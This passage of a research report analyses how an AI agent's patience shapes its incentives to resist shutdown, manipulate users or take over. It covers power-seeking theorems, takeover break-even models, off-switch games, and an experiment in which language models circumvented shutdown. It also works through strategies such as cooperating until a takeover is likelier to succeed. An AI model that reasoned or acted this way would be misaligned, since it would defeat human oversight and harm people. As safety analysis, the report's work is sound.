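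Turner and colleagues prove the general result for $\gamma = 1$, where an agent cares only about its average reward in the long run. For any given state and any set of rewards, at least half of the ways of shuffling the rewards make it optimal to avoid ending up in that state forever. Shutdown is such a state, so optimal agents tend to avoid it. They also prove that keeping options open tends to be optimal at every discount factor, but only if the larger set of options contains an exact copy of the smaller one. The shop doesn't meet this condition, because closing takes effect at once and selling plants requires a refit first. Turner and colleagues describe such symmetries as hard to satisfy.

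As Turner and colleagues point out, this result is about goals in the abstract, and developers don't choose goals by shuffling rewards. They add that it may still be hard to specify a goal that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking, and they warn that trained agents are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depend on the expected utility of outcomes. Turner has since called optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment.

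An agent could also avoid shutdown without trying to take over. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems do not show that agents that avoid shutdown would also take over. Most people would find money useful, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. To show that agents will disempower humanity, someone would have to show that they care about little besides gaining resources. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that removing humans might reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer others to interact with.

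One of Thorstad's objections is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. The agent can move freely within the network but can never leave it. In the shop example, if closure leads to ten such states instead of one, a patient agent has thirteen lasting states available, ten of them in Dreamland, so it closes the shop in 10/13 of the shuffles. If the counting argument is sound, developers can make agents safe by adding enough Dreamland states. But if a sensible agent would treat those states as much the same, the number of states is not a good guide to its behavior.

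The second answer is clearly right, and it makes the counting argument much weaker. The simpler argument still holds, because an agent with a specific goal, such as selling plants, can't achieve it once people have switched it off.

Thorstad overstates one part of the result by presenting the tendency to avoid shutdown as holding at any discount rate. Turner and colleagues prove it only for $\gamma = 1$, and in the shop example an agent that looks one step ahead has no such tendency.

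### What a takeover is worth

An agent may want to avoid a shutdown and still find that escaping human control costs too much. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out how much an agent would pay. The agent earns a reward of $r$ at each step. As long as humans are in control, there is a probability $p$ at each step that they shut it down permanently, after which it earns nothing. It therefore reaches the second step with probability $1-p$, the third with probability $(1-p)^2$, and so on. The value of staying under control is

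$$V_{\text{stay}} = r + \gamma(1-p)r + \gamma^2(1-p)^2r + \dots = \frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

If an agent has a probability $p$ of being shut down at each step, its discount factor is multiplied by $1-p$, just as it is by the risk that the artist leaves town. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $p = 0.01$, the effective discount factor is 0.9801, and the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 50. The risk of shutdown therefore also gives the agent less reason to look after its long-term relationships with people.

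Alternatively, the agent can take over. This costs it $C$ and a step's reward, but afterwards it earns $r$ at every step with no risk of shutdown:

$$V_{\text{takeover}} = -C + \gamma r + \gamma^2 r + \dots = -C + \frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma}.$$

Setting the two values equal gives the break-even cost, the most the agent would pay to take over:

$$C^* = r\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}\right).$$

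With values measured in steps of reward, three of Saklakov's cases come out like this:

| Discount factor | Risk of shutdown per step | Value of staying | Value of a free takeover | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.26 | 9 | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.33 | 1 | −0.33 |

The most patient agent would give up almost 49 steps of reward to escape a 1% risk of shutdown at each step. The least patient agent faces a 50% risk at each step, but it wouldn't take over even if it gave up only the step of reward lost during the takeover. That lost step is the only reason it holds back. If it could keep earning during the takeover, it would give up as much as 0.67 steps of reward to take over, and a takeover that required giving up no reward would be worthwhile at any discount factor above zero.

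Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt instead led to immediate shutdown, an agent with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ and a shutdown risk of $p = 0.01$ would need at least a 51% chance of success to make even an attempt with no other downside worthwhile. At $\gamma = 0.999$, with the same shutdown risk, a 9% chance would be enough, so a more patient agent would accept much worse odds.

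A patient agent may also wait for a better chance of success. Suppose the agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ has a 60% chance of taking over now and will have a 95% chance in ten steps. A free attempt now is worth about 59 steps of reward, while cooperating for ten steps and then attacking is worth about 86. The agent's good behaviour during those ten steps would not help predict what it did next. Saklakov acknowledges that the analysis gets harder if waiting makes a takeover easier.

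In the model, the agent's reward also stays the same after the humans are gone. That may be realistic for an agent that makes paperclips, but one that runs a shop would have no customers. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $p = 0.01$, losing half its reward would make taking over slightly worse for the agent than staying, even if the takeover had no other downside.

Finally, Saklakov treats the chance of shutdown as fixed, whereas people are more likely to shut down an agent that behaves badly. If good conduct lowered the risk from 1% to one in 10,000, the agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ would expect 99.02 steps of reward from staying under control, just above the 99 it would get from a free takeover, so it would no longer have a motive to take over. If people could promise never to shut the agent down, it would have nothing to gain from a takeover, but they would give up the control they were trying to protect.

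Saklakov argues that if an agent wouldn't lose by taking over, humans who know this will try to shut it down first, and the agent will expect them to. Peace is therefore stable only if a takeover would leave the agent worse off. For an agent that shares human values, Saklakov guarantees this by setting $C$ higher than any possible gain. The finding that such an agent never takes over is thus true by definition, and it gives developers no method for building one.

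Saklakov also claims that almost all reward functions lead a misaligned agent to prevent its own shutdown, citing Turner and colleagues. Their theorem guarantees this for only half of the shuffles, and in the shop example a quarter of the goals favour closing.

### The shutdown button

An agent could resist control without overthrowing anyone. The philosopher Elliott Thornley considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to stop people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) sets out Thornley's assumptions, most of which concern consistency. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C, and it must always want a higher chance of an outcome it prefers. The agent also plans ahead by predicting its own later choices, and it cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about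 the interference itself.

Thornley proves that such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will reliably try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. It can be trusted to leave the button alone only when it has no preference between the two. This is because interfering raises the chance of the outcome the agent prefers, and the proof assumes the agent doesn't mind interfering.

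As in Saklakov's model, if an agent must give up reward to prevent a button press, a more patient agent will give up more, because it has more future reward to lose.

Thorstad replies that Thornley's theorem leaves out the fact that people can ask an agent to stop. An agent might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone has asked it to, just as Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to. A request can change what the agent believes, because it is evidence that carrying on would do harm. The off-switch game, a well-known model of an agent unsure what people want, relies on the same idea. A request can also change what the agent values, because ignoring a request is different from carrying on when nobody has objected.

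Both replies work for an agent that cares about what people want, but they are much weaker for one that cares only about profit. If Luna's owners asked it to close a profitable shop, Luna would learn that they wanted it closed, but the shop would be just as profitable. Thorstad accepts that an agent unconcerned with human preferences might resist, and argues that those who expect catastrophe need to show that developers are likely to build such an agent. Thornley's argument that full alignment is difficult doesn't show this, since an agent can be far from fully aligned and still be unwilling to cause a catastrophe after an urgent warning.

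Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to show that trained agents are likely to resist human control. In their model, training fixes how an agent behaves in situations it has met, but every goal consistent with that behaviour is equally likely. They then put the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or move to states it can keep returning to. For any goal that favours shutting down, they can swap two rewards to get an equally likely goal that favours carrying on, provided the discount factor $\gamma$ is high enough. The more states the agent can keep returning to, the more swaps there are, so the chance that it shuts down can become very small.

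Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. It would imply that learning not to steal garden snakes makes a person no less likely to steal an albino one. Modern AI systems learn general concepts such as theft, so an agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests in familiar situations will probably honour them in many unfamiliar ones. Experiments are needed to find out how far this holds for requests with much higher stakes.

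The experiments so far involve low stakes. Thorstad reviews one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut that rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When told that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that telling three leading models exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance.

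This is evidence that language models can resist a shutdown, but it is weak evidence that long horizons lead them to do so. The models had a short task, and a shutdown would have stopped them from finishing it. An agent that cared about nothing beyond the last maths problem could have behaved the same way.

Thornley and colleagues have also tried to build agents that are indifferent to how long they run. These agents prefer one course of events to another only if both last equally long. The researchers trained agents in small grid worlds to choose at random between a shorter run and a longer one, and to collect as many coins as possible in the time they had. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

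Thorstad objects that agents are much less useful if they choose longer runs no more often than shorter ones, even when a longer run would let them collect far more coins. An AI shop manager built this way wouldn't fight its owners' decision to close, but it would be as likely to let the lease lapse as to renew it, however good the next three years looked.

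## The view that the objective matters more than the horizon

Developers could keep an agent's long horizon and change its objective, instead of making the agent indifferent to how long it runs. On this view, a longer horizon makes an agent better at getting whatever its reward measures, whether that helps or harms people.

### Two invented cases

Two invented cases show how the same patience can have opposite results. In both, an AI assistant can give a user honest help and earn a reward of 1 per period forever, for a discounted return of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

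In the first case, the assistant can flatter the user instead. Flattery earns 1.5 once, and then the user sees through it and leaves. Honesty wins when

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > 1.5, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad \gamma > \frac{1}{3}.$$

In the second case, the assistant can make the user dependent on it. This earns only 0.5 now, because the user finds it irritating, but 2 in every later period, because the user can no longer manage alone. Dependence wins when

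$$0.5 + \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma} > \frac{1}{1-\gamma}, \quad\text{which also simplifies to}\quad \gamma > \frac{1}{3}.$$

| Discount factor | Honest help | Flattery | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.5 | 18.5 |

So a patient assistant helps honestly if its only alternative is flattery, but manipulates the user if it can make them dependent instead. If all three options are available, a developer can't make honest help strictly the best one by adjusting only the discount factor. The assistant flatters the user when the discount factor is below 1/3 and makes the user dependent when it is above 1/3, and both are harmful.

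Changing the reward works better. If the reward measured what the user gains, with flattery worth nothing and dependence worth 0.5 per period, honest help would earn the highest return at every discount factor.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a similar pattern in two toy models of a recommender system in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one, clickbait gets more engagement at first but makes users lose trust in the recommendations, so only a system with a short horizon chooses it. They note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

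In the other, the system can leave a user called Bob alone, which earns 10 per step, or show him conspiracy theories. Bob hates these at first, so the system gets −100, but they turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates them at +100 from then on. In total, converting Bob earns less than leaving him alone over two steps (0 against 20) but more over three (100 against 30).

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of such models. If permanently changing a user brings a higher average reward than the system could ever get without the change, then making the change is optimal over a long enough horizon. A short horizon can prevent some manipulation, since a system trained over five steps can't learn a trick that takes six. But it doesn't prevent manipulation that works quickly, such as clickbait.

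### Planning depth as an amplifier

In the invented cases the agent cares only about its own reward. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) varied both how far ahead simulated agents looked and how much they cared about the other player. The agents used active inference, a framework from neuroscience in which an agent chooses the actions with the lowest "expected free energy". In this study, minimizing it amounts to seeking high payoffs while also placing some value on learning about the partner.

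The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. An agent scored each action by adding $1-\lambda$ times its own expected payoff to $\lambda$ times its partner's. The weight $\lambda$, which the researchers call empathy, ranged from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for a fully altruistic one.

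An agent should cooperate even in a single round, whatever its partner does, if this weight $\lambda$ is above 0.4. Against a partner who will cooperate, cooperating scores 3 and defecting scores $5(1-\lambda)$, so cooperating is better if $\lambda$ is above 0.4. Against a partner who will defect, cooperating scores $5\lambda$ and defecting scores 1, so the threshold is only 0.2.

In the main test, an agent that looked one, two or three rounds ahead played 100 rounds with an equally empathic partner that looked only one round ahead. The share of rounds in which both cooperated came out like this:

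| Empathy weight λ | One round ahead | Three rounds ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 5.4% | 3.5% |
| 0.3 | 19.5% | 14.1% |
| 0.4 | 52.9% | 46.1% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 83.6% |
| 0.7 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Deeper planning reduced cooperation slightly when $\lambda$ was between 0.2 and 0.4, and made almost no difference at other values. The effect was more consistent in a simplified version where agents did not learn about their partners. In that version, looking four rounds ahead instead of one lowered cooperation in eight of nine combinations of payoffs and empathy, by up to 22 percentage points.

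The result reversed against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move. With $\lambda$ at 0.3, looking two rounds ahead instead of one raised the agent's cooperation from 47% to 95% of rounds, and its average payoff from 2.37 to 2.93. This happened because planning ahead changes an agent's choice only if the agent expects that choice to affect what its partner does next. The agents' model predicted that tit-for-tat would almost certainly cooperate after an agent cooperated and defect after it defected. For the other fixed strategies that Albarracin and colleagues tested, the agent's last move barely changed the prediction.

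Between equally empathic agents, $\lambda$ mattered far more than planning depth. The agents almost never both cooperated when $\lambda$ was 0.1 and almost always did when it was 0.7, while planning two more rounds ahead never changed the rate of mutual cooperation by more than 7 points. Selfish agents never cooperated, even when they learned to predict each other's moves. However, planning one more round ahead doubled cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner, which limits the claim that the objective matters more than the horizon.

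Empathy also made agents exploitable. An agent with $\lambda$ at 0.6 predicted almost perfectly that a constant defector would defect, but still cooperated with it, earning nothing while the defector earned 5 a round.

These simulations are small, and planning depth reflects foresight as well as patience, because the agent neither predicts the rounds beyond its limit nor gives them any weight. The researchers also set $\lambda$ directly, whereas developers have to train a language model to care about people, using a reward that may be wrong.

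### When the reward is wrong

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) cites a textbook example of a misspecified objective. A vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best plan is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. A robot that considered only its next reward wouldn't do this, because dumping dirt earns nothing. The flaw in the reward does no harm until the robot can plan far enough ahead to exploit it. Good behaviour by a short-sighted agent is therefore weak evidence that its objective is safe for one that plans further ahead.

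Human ratings have a similar flaw. Developers train most AI assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge responses and the assistant learns to produce the kind they prefer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out that people can be fooled into approving of unhelpful responses, which rewards deception. They add that training on single responses discourages an assistant from asking what the user meant. Collecting the ratings later might reduce some of these problems, and experiments on the timing of feedback test whether it does.

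### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a human and an AI act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what that reward depends on. Nobody writes the objective down, so the AI has to work it out from what the human does. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a person and a robot preparing a meal together. The robot doesn't know which meal the person wants, and both get a reward only if they make the right one.

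Patience is useful here. Suppose that asking about the person's tastes lowers tonight's reward by 1, because dinner is late, but raises the reward from every later dinner by 0.5. Asking is worthwhile if $0.5\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is more than 1, which requires a discount factor $\gamma$ above 2/3. The robot can't gain by flattering the cook, since its reward depends on making the meal the cook wanted, not on the cook's opinion of the robot.

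Until recently, researchers had solved only very small assistance games. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft. The assistant had to infer the design from the builder's actions, out of more than $10^{400}$ possibilities. A simulated builder working alone completed 71% of a house using 200 block placements and removals. With the assistant, the same builder completed 80% using 158. The assistant also reduced the work of human players, who rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When the assistant made the walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

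This is good evidence that the method can produce a useful assistant for a complicated goal. It is weaker evidence that developers can avoid specifying objectives, because the training program had the design for every house and could score each block as right or wrong. Nobody has a design like that for what people want from a shop manager. The assistant also needs an accurate model of how people behave, or it will draw wrong conclusions from what they do.

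### The off-switch game

An agent whose goal is the human's reward may have a reason to let the human switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a one-round game in which the agent can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and only the human knows which. Taking it is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$ on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who judges correctly allows the action when it is good and switches the agent off when it is bad. Deferring to the human is therefore worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$ on average, which is 4 more than acting without deferring. A shutdown is good for the agent because it avoids a loss of 10.

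The gain shrinks if the human makes mistakes. Let $e$ be the chance that the human makes the wrong decision, whether the action is good or bad, and let $p$ be the chance that the action is good. Deferring is then worth

$$10p(1-e) - 10(1-p)e = 10(p-e).$$

Taking the action is worth $10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$. If $p$ is at least 0.5, so that acting is no worse than switching off, the gain from deferring is

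$$10(p-e) - (20p-10) = 10(1-p-e).$$

With $p = 0.6$ this is $4 - 10e$, which falls to zero when the human is wrong 40% of the time. In general, the agent gains by deferring only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the agent.

| Chance the action is good | Take the action | Defer to a human who never errs | Defer to a human who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
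| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

An agent that is 99% sure would rather not ask someone who is wrong 5% of the time, and one that is completely certain gains nothing by asking even a perfect judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but reach the same conclusion. They give the example of a self-driving car, which shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the solution to any belief the agent might have and any pattern of human error.

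Here too, patience strengthens an unsure agent's reason to accept correction and a confident agent's reason to avoid it. If the human decides once and the action then has the same effect in every period, a discount factor of $\gamma$ multiplies every value in the table by $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the unsure agent's gain from deferring to a perfect judge rises from 4 to 400, and the confident agent's loss from deferring to the fallible human rises from 0.4 to 40.

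An agent that is confident but wrong about its objective is dangerous because it would treat a correct order to shut down as a human mistake. Developers could try to keep the agent uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that exaggerated uncertainty makes an agent less useful, and that this loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### What the human doesn't know

The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and find that even a perfectly rational human isn't always worth asking. In their example, an agent has some code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, while the agent knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally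 likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because running unknown code on that version has an average payoff of −1. A user with version 2.0 should agree, and the average payoff over all four combinations is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. So an agent that shares the user's goal exactly still has a reason to act without the user's approval.

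If the agent could tell the user everything it knew, it could always defer without loss. But smaller improvements in what the user knows can make the agent defer less. In a variant of the example, the user gets a more precise version number. This raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.33, but under the best strategy the agent now asks less often. A developer who looked only at results would see a better assistant and might not notice that it deferred less often.

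An agent can also misread the human's attempts to correct it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a robot helping a person finish a shape from toy blocks. One shape needs two more blocks at the side. The other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants the first shape and puts a block at the side. The robot assumes that people act as if they were working alone, so it expects this move for certain if the person wants the first shape and half the time if the person wants the second. If the robot gave the first shape a probability of $b$ beforehand, it now gives it

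$$\frac{b}{b + \frac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

If $b$ was below 1/3, the result is below 1/2, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. The person wouldn't have done any better by putting their own block on top. So if the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong goal, nothing the person builds can stop it from pursuing that goal.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this with a robot that treats the human's moves as signals. It infers that a block at the side means the first shape, because someone who wanted the second would have put the block on top to make that clear. One move is then enough to identify the goal, whatever the robot believed before. Their proof covers games in which each goal has its own signal and signalling does not reduce the payoff, and it assumes an almost perfectly rational human.

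These models cover only part of what people mean by accepting correction. *Human Control* (2023) lists criteria for corrigibility that AI safety researchers proposed in 2015. Under these criteria, a corrigible agent must also not deceive its programmers, and it should repair a broken shutdown button or report it. No algorithm developed by 2023 met all the criteria.

### People who change their minds

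*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee for repeated assistance games. Over enough rounds, a human and an assistant who learn separately can get at least $1 - 1/e$ (where $e$ is now the mathematical constant), or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt. The human's preferences may vary from round to round, but the assistant cannot affect them.

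Real assistants can affect people's preferences, and this reopens the problem that assistance games were meant to solve. If an agent is rewarded for satisfying a person's preferences and can also change them, it gains by making the person easier to please, as happened with Bob.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which version of a person should count, and find a serious flaw in each. A rule that counts what people want at each moment rewards the system for converting Bob. Counting only what they wanted at the start can trap them, as it does Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that serves his original wish pushes him into poetry and keeps him there while he is miserable. A more cautious rule allows only behaviour that every version of the person would consider at least as good as having no AI, which in Bob's case means the system does nothing.

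They also describe Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone. But the two cases have exactly the same actions, ratings and effects, so a rule based only on these must treat Diana and Bob alike, however far ahead the agent plans.

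## Whether the agent goes on needing humans

Developers who can't be sure what an agent values can still ask what it would lose by harming people. An agent that runs a shop would lose its customers, while one that makes paperclips might lose nothing. Much of the disagreement over whether patience makes agents cooperative or dangerous comes from different assumptions about how much they would lose.

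### What the agent keeps without people

Thompson's monopolist AI can earn 40 a period by taxing people, but only 10 once it has plundered them, because people who lose everything stop producing. Saklakov's agent earns the same reward after a takeover as before it. Let $k$ be an agent's income without people's cooperation divided by its income with it. $k$ is 0.25 for Thompson's AI and 1 for Saklakov's agent. It would be close to 0 for a shop with no customers left, and above 1 for the agent that Cohen and colleagues describe, which seizes control of its own reward and gives itself the maximum.

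Thompson concludes that the worst kind of theft happens only if people can't punish the AI, can't flee to a rival and face an AI that is impatient. But this also depends on the AI's income falling after the plunder. If the AI could then earn as much from robots as it had from a thriving population, 40 a period, the discount factor needed to deter it from plunder would rise from 2/3 to 1, so it would plunder people however patient it was.

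The models also differ in how much danger humans pose to the agent. Thompson's monopolist faces no danger from humans, while Saklakov's agent faces a risk $p$ of shutdown at every step. A fair comparison has to vary both $k$ and $p$.

### Combining the two models

The following calculation is this report's own. It takes Saklakov's model, sets the extra cost of a takeover, $C$, to zero, and multiplies the agent's reward after the takeover by $k$. A takeover is then worth $\gamma k r/(1-\gamma)$, and staying under human control is worth $r/(1-\gamma(1-p))$ as before. The takeover loses when

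$$k < \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma\,(1-\gamma(1-p))}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, staying is worth 50.25 steps of reward and a takeover is worth $99k$, so the takeover loses if $k$ is below about 0.51. If the risk is 0.1%, staying is worth 90.99 steps and the break-even value of $k$ rises to about 0.92. Other discount factors give these break-even values:

| Discount factor | 1% risk of shutdown per step | 0.1% risk of shutdown per step |
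|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 0.999 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

When the value is above 1, the agent would stay even if it could keep its whole reward without people, because it would lose one step of reward during the takeover and it discounts future reward too heavily for later gains to make up for that.

The more patient the agent, the smaller the share of its reward it needs to keep after a takeover for the takeover to be worthwhile. With a 1% risk of shutdown at each step, an agent under human control can expect to run for about 100 steps, so staying under control is never worth more than 100 steps of reward. The value of a takeover has no such limit. For a patient agent, the break-even share is roughly the expected number of steps before shutdown, divided by the sum of that number and the agent's effective horizon. With 100 expected steps,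 the share is one half for a horizon of 100 and one eleventh for a horizon of 1,000.

A patient version of Thompson's AI therefore protects what people produce, while a patient version of this agent sacrifices nearly all of it. With no risk of shutdown, the break-even value would be $1/\gamma$, which is more than 1, so the agent would never gain by removing people who added anything to its reward.

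### Being useful and being a threat

People can thus give an agent less reason to take over by adding more to its reward or by lowering its risk of shutdown. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that would keep 95% of its reward without people gains by taking over once the risk of shutdown exceeds about 0.06% per step. The threshold rises to about 1% for an agent that would keep half its reward, and to about 9% for one that would keep a tenth. People can therefore switch agents off more freely, without giving them a reason to resist, when the agents need people more.

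An agent's owners can decide how readily they would shut it down, but they have much less control over how much it depends on people in general. A shop that replaces its staff with a kiosk, or a warehouse that buys robots, saves money and makes it slightly easier for every agent to manage without humans. No single company has much reason to weigh that effect against its savings.

The agent's objective also affects $k$. If its reward depends on people making their own choices, a takeover destroys the reward, and $k$ stays near 0 even when machines can do all the work. If its reward is human welfare as the agent defines it, $k$ could be above 1, since nobody could object to the definition after a takeover.

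### Ants and bees

People who expect AIs to stop needing us often point out that humans don't trade with ants. *We Don't Trade with Ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that this is because we can't tell ants what we want or that we would pay for it. AIs can talk to us, so that obstacle won't apply. Ants could do useful work for us, such as cleaning pipes, chasing other insects off crops and mending cracks that people can't reach. We couldn't take that work by force, since killing the ants yields only dirt and crumbs. Grace guesses that a million ants, which eat about $3 worth of sugar a day, could clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria for $5 a day, while light cleaning by people costs about $35 an hour in the US.

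Critics of the essay reply that trade takes more than communication. The ants would also have to keep their bargains, work reliably and use fewer resources than any machine that could do the same job. Critics expect humans to fail the last condition, because an AI could eventually build something that does any human task with fewer resources. Grace accepts that people may one day be less useful to AIs than ants could be to us, but argues that this needn't happen at the same time as AIs become very powerful. In the combined model, a takeover could then become possible for an agent years before it became worthwhile.

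A thought experiment called the parable of the bees suggests a more hopeful outcome. In 10,000 BC, learned bees worry that humans will one day be strong enough to wipe them out. Humans do become that strong, but the bees don't foresee that humans will want them to pollinate crops. By the same reasoning, a powerful AI might find uses for people that we can't imagine, since greater ability makes both cooperation and destruction easier.

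But greater ability also makes substitutes easier to obtain, which the parable leaves out. It is also unclear whether the bees got a good deal. Beekeepers control how their bees breed, quiet them with smoke, take their honey and kill queens that don't suit them, which is closer to Thompson's taxation than to trade. Being useful also offers little protection against unintended harm. For example, only half of the bumblebee species found in Oklahoma in 1949 were still there in 2013.

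A better reason to expect AI agents to go on needing humans for a while is that most human power comes from society, not from individual intelligence. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average person today, who can order drinks from across the ocean. Building the first atomic bombs took a hundred thousand people several years. An AI somewhat cleverer than any one person would therefore gain more by selling its work than by building a separate economy. This argument is weaker for an AI that can run a hundred thousand copies of itself, and Grace expects AIs to be better than people at coordinating and at absorbing what humanity knows.

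### Comparative advantage

An AI could be better than people at every task and still gain by trading with them. Suppose that in an hour an AI with a robot can write 1,000 product descriptions or pack 100 boxes, while a person can write 2 descriptions or pack 10 boxes. For each box it packs, the AI gives up writing ten descriptions, while the person gives up only a fifth of one. This gives the person what economists call a comparative advantage in packing, so the AI should spend its time writing and pay the person to pack.

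Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* applies comparative advantage to radiology. The computing power an AI would need for a task that requires a lot of context could instead diagnose thousands of other scans, so the radiologist should do that task. Thompson uses the same idea to explain why a superintelligence would leave zinc production to humans, since it could use its computing power for something like interstellar engineering.

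But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a wage that people can live on. The person in the example packs in an hour what the AI packs in six minutes, so the AI will pay no more for that hour than six minutes of its own time are worth. The person can earn up to $50 an hour if an hour of the AI's time is worth $500, but at most ten cents if computing becomes so cheap that the AI's hour is worth $1. Wages are therefore protected by a shortage of computing power, which AI companies are working to end.

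The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* that people can keep specialising and trading because AIs are far from perfect substitutes for them. Tabarrok agreed with a reader that guaranteed work would not necessarily pay enough to buy enough food, and called the hopeful case plausible and supported by history, but not a mathematical deduction. Tabarrok's *What About The Horses?* (2025) addresses one of the most common objections, that horses must have kept some comparative advantage over engines and yet lost their jobs and most of their population. It also discusses responses from Matthew Barnett and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who accept that human labour would keep some value but think it may be worth less than the cost of keeping a person alive.

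The theory also assumes that each side can refuse to trade. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that horses never agreed to work for their owners and couldn't opt out. In the economist David Ricardo's original example, England and Portugal both gain by exchanging cloth and wine, because each could otherwise make its own. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, specialising would still be efficient, but the Portuguese might get nothing for their work.

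An AI may also want the resources people use more than it wants their labour. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the research institute MIRI considers an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for the Earth would reduce the energy it collects by less than half a billionth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, and says Arnault would still refuse. To trade for the sunlight, people would have to use it to make something the AI valued more than what it could make with the same light. Comparative advantage gives no reason to expect that, because it compares ways of dividing up work and doesn't count the food, land and energy that keep the workers alive.

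*What Will Remain for People to Do* gives two further reasons why some paid work might remain. Customers may prefer work done by people, and people may insist on human judgement in moral matters. These preferences could protect jobs for a long time in an economy that people run, but they wouldn't give an agent a reason to keep people after a takeover unless it shared them.

### When the end is in sight

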